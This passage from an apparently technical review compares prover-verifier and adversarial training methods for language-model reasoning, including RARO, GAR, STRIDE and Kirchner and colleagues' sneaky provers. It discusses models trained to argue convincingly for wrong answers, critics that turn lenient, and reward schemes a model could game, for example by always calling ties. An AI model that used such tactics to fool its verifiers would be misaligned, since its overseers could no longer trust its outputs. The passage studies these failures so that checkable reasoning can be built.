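| Known labels, three votes, penalty weight 0.1 | 75.56% |
| Known labels and recent responses, three votes | 76.27% |
| Known labels and recent responses, eight votes | 77.02% |

All four versions ended above the starting score, which is encouraging after the unprotected run collapsed. But with 541 prompts, each score has a standard error of nearly two points, so the ranking of the versions could be partly due to chance. The runs were also only a quarter as long as the one that collapsed, so the safeguards may only delay collapse. Training with a separate 20-billion-parameter verifier did much better, raising the score to 82.41% in 200 steps. Sharing weights removes the need for a separate verifier, but the method still needs examples with known labels.

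#### Why RARO can share weights

RARO also uses one model as policy and critic, and its critic did not become lenient in this way. *Escaping the Verifier* argues for sharing because one model needs less memory than two, each role may benefit from what the other learns, and the program can train both roles in a single batch. A RARO training step took 15% longer than one of ordinary reinforcement learning on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath. Accuracy on DeepMath was 41.3% with a shared model and 39.4% with separate models. Each figure has a standard error of 1.9 points, so sharing did no visible harm, but its benefit could be due to chance.

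RARO's source labels probably protect it, because they always show which answer came from the expert, so the training program can reward the critic for being right. The program also uses the policy's reward to train only the policy's answers, and the critic's reward to train only the critic's verdicts. If it added the two rewards together on the mathematics tasks, the model would do best to call every comparison a tie, because a tie earns the two roles a total of 1.15 and any other verdict earns 1. Shared weights therefore seem most dangerous when nothing outside the model checks the judge's verdicts.

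#### Two provers in one model

Kirchner and colleagues use a separate verifier, but their helpful and sneaky provers share weights. They suspect that this sharing made the helpful prover less accurate towards the end of each round. Half of the training rewards convincing wrong answers to the same kind of problem, and only the prompt distinguishes the two roles.

Kim and Lee saw a similar decline when they reproduced the method. In their own version of the game, one model, the translator, rewrites finished solutions and plays both an honest and a sneaky role. The translator learned to keep the required answer almost every time in its honest role. Sharing weights may therefore be more harmful when the model also has to solve the problem. Training a helpful prover alone against the same verifiers would test this more directly.

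### Labels for answers but not for steps

In GAN training, each sample comes from either the data set or the generator, so it can be labelled automatically. Kirchner and colleagues' method needs problems with known answers, and they expect it to be less useful where such answers are too hard or expensive to collect. Clear writing learned on labelled problems may carry over to unlabelled ones, but they could not test this because they trained on only one data set.

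Checking a solution against a known answer also labels only the whole solution, so one with nine correct steps and one mistake counts as wrong. Having people label every step is expensive, so several groups have tried to infer which steps are correct from final answers.

#### Matching each step to the outcome

GAR cuts a solution into $n$ slices, and its discriminator gives each slice a verdict $v_i$ of 1 for sound or 0 for unsound. Let $c$ be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The alignment reward in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* is the share of verdicts that match the outcome:

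$$R^a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[v_i = c]$$

In the example with nine sound steps and one slip, a discriminator that judges soundness perfectly approves nine slices and rejects one, which earns it 0.1. One that rejects all ten earns 1. The discriminator maximizes its average reward by approving a slice only if solutions containing it succeed more than half the time. It should therefore reject a sound opening step on a hard problem that the model solves in 30% of its attempts. The reward trains the discriminator to predict success, which is related to soundness but not the same.

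The paper acknowledges that this signal can be noisy, and says the discriminator's other reward, which uses source labels, makes learning more stable. As evidence, it reports that the reasoning model is slightly more accurate when the discriminator trains on both rewards, but this doesn't measure the discriminator's stability.

GAR also starts with step labels. Before the joint training, OpenAI's o4-mini judged slices from a tenth of the training problems, and the discriminator learned from those judgements. This is much cheaper than hiring people, but the discriminator can learn o4-mini's mistakes.

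#### Comments instead of scores

*STRIDE* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier's comments on each step without turning them into a reward. The verifier comments on every step and then gives a verdict on the whole solution, and its reward depends only on whether that verdict is right. If the generator's solution is wrong and the verifier rejects it, *STRIDE* finds the first step that the verifier criticised. The generator then tries again from that step and from each earlier one, with the verifier's comments in its prompt. It receives a reward only for a correct final answer. If a misleading comment makes every new attempt fail, all the advantages are zero and the generator learns nothing from those attempts.

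The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, for a 7-billion-parameter generator.

| Training | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 74.6% |
| Retries from the criticised step, without comments | 74.8% |
| Retries from the criticised step, with comments | 78.5% |
| Retries from every step up to it, without comments | 79.1% |
| Retries from every step up to it, with comments | 84.6% |
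| The same, plus rewards for individual steps | 82.6% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that step rewards are hard to align with final answers and make updates unreliable. The last row is only weak evidence for this, because the drop amounts to ten problems. The benefit of the comments is clearer, although retrying from several places helped a good deal without them.

The verifier did get better at locating errors. By GPT-5's grading, the rate at which it located the error correctly rose from 8% to 68% during training. Finding the faulty step helps the verifier reach the right overall verdict, and approving the sound steps before that one doesn't reduce its reward. GAR's alignment reward would penalise those approvals.

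Zhang and colleagues overstate their case when they claim that rewarding only final answers guarantees that the retries do no harm. A retry that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning still earns the full reward. The experiment also doesn't show that such a verifier could withstand a sneaky prover, because STRIDE's generator gets no reward for convincing the verifier and so has no incentive to look for arguments that fool it.

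#### A partial precedent in GANs

Some GANs generate an image of a requested class, and their training data can contain wrong class labels. In 2018 Kiran Thekumparampil and colleagues dealt with this by corrupting the labels of generated images at the same rates as in the training data before the discriminator saw them. The generator could then match the corrupted data only by producing the right classes. This resembles applying the same augmentation to real and generated images.

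The method would help less with provers, because it assumes that label errors are random. Flawed solutions that reach the right answer aren't a random sample, since a prover can learn to write more of them if they score well. Corrupting more labels would not show which steps were wrong.

### Being right and being checkable

When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to get correct answers, its solutions grew longer and solved each problem in several ways. The solutions later became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. People's judgements of the solutions worsened most on problems the model couldn't solve reliably, where checking matters most.

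Training against a verifier kept the solutions readable but reduced accuracy. Kim and Lee give the original accuracy as about 60% on grade-school problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

They also think they may have overestimated how much accuracy is lost by training for clarity. Their prover has to find the answer and explain it in the same text, so training it to write clearly can remove messy working that helps it solve the problem. They could also have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but clearer, although they knew of no principled way to choose when. They suggested training a second model to turn the prover's working into a readable proof.

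#### Solving first, explaining later

Kim and Lee first train a solver for correct answers and freeze it, then use a translator in two roles. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it gets the true answer and argues for a different one.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Prover that solves and explains together | 22.3% |
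| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |

The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases, so almost no accuracy was lost. This test is less demanding than it may appear, because the translator is given the solver's final answer and asked to end with it. Separating solving from translating clearly protects accuracy, but it is harder to tell whether the rewritten solutions are easier to check.

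The gap to the joint prover also needs some caution. The joint prover's sneaky role received the true answer, and its rewards used standardised scores. Its training stopped in the fourth round because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one, while the translator trained for eight rounds. The models were also small and old, with Llama-2-7b-chat as the solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. The result doesn't show that a larger prover would lose 35 points by combining the tasks, and the original experiment suggests a smaller loss.

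#### What happens when the solver is wrong?

The solver fails on 43% of the test problems, and on those a faithful translator has to keep the wrong answer. In the theory, a sound verifier rejects the result. When the solver is wrong during training, Kim and Lee also reverse the sign of the reward for an above-average verifier score, which should discourage the faithful translator from arguing convincingly for a mistake.

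The reversal only partly discourages convincing rewrites of wrong solutions, because any below-average score gets a reward of −2. Suppose four faithful rewrites of a wrong solution have standardised scores of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Their rewards are then −1.34, −0.45, −2 and −2. Training favours the mildly convincing rewrite over the two unconvincing ones, so safety in these cases still depends mainly on the verifier.

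#### Can people check the result?

CycleGAN is a partial precedent for placing two demands on one output. It produced realistic maps with photographs encoded in their faint detail. A translator could similarly meet its two demands without writing a good proof, because the program checks only the final answer and the verifier may miss a gap in the argument.

One of Kim and Lee's examples contains such a gap, though it looks more like an omission than a trick. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator writes that yesterday's figure is 42 and today's is 126, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes the same two steps and answers 126. Before training, the faithful translator's version was much wordier but showed the addition.

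Kim and Lee report that solutions generally became shorter and more structured, but they ran no tests with people. A shorter solution can save readers time or leave them to fill in a step. Measuring people's speed and accuracy, as Kirchner and colleagues did, would show which effect is larger.
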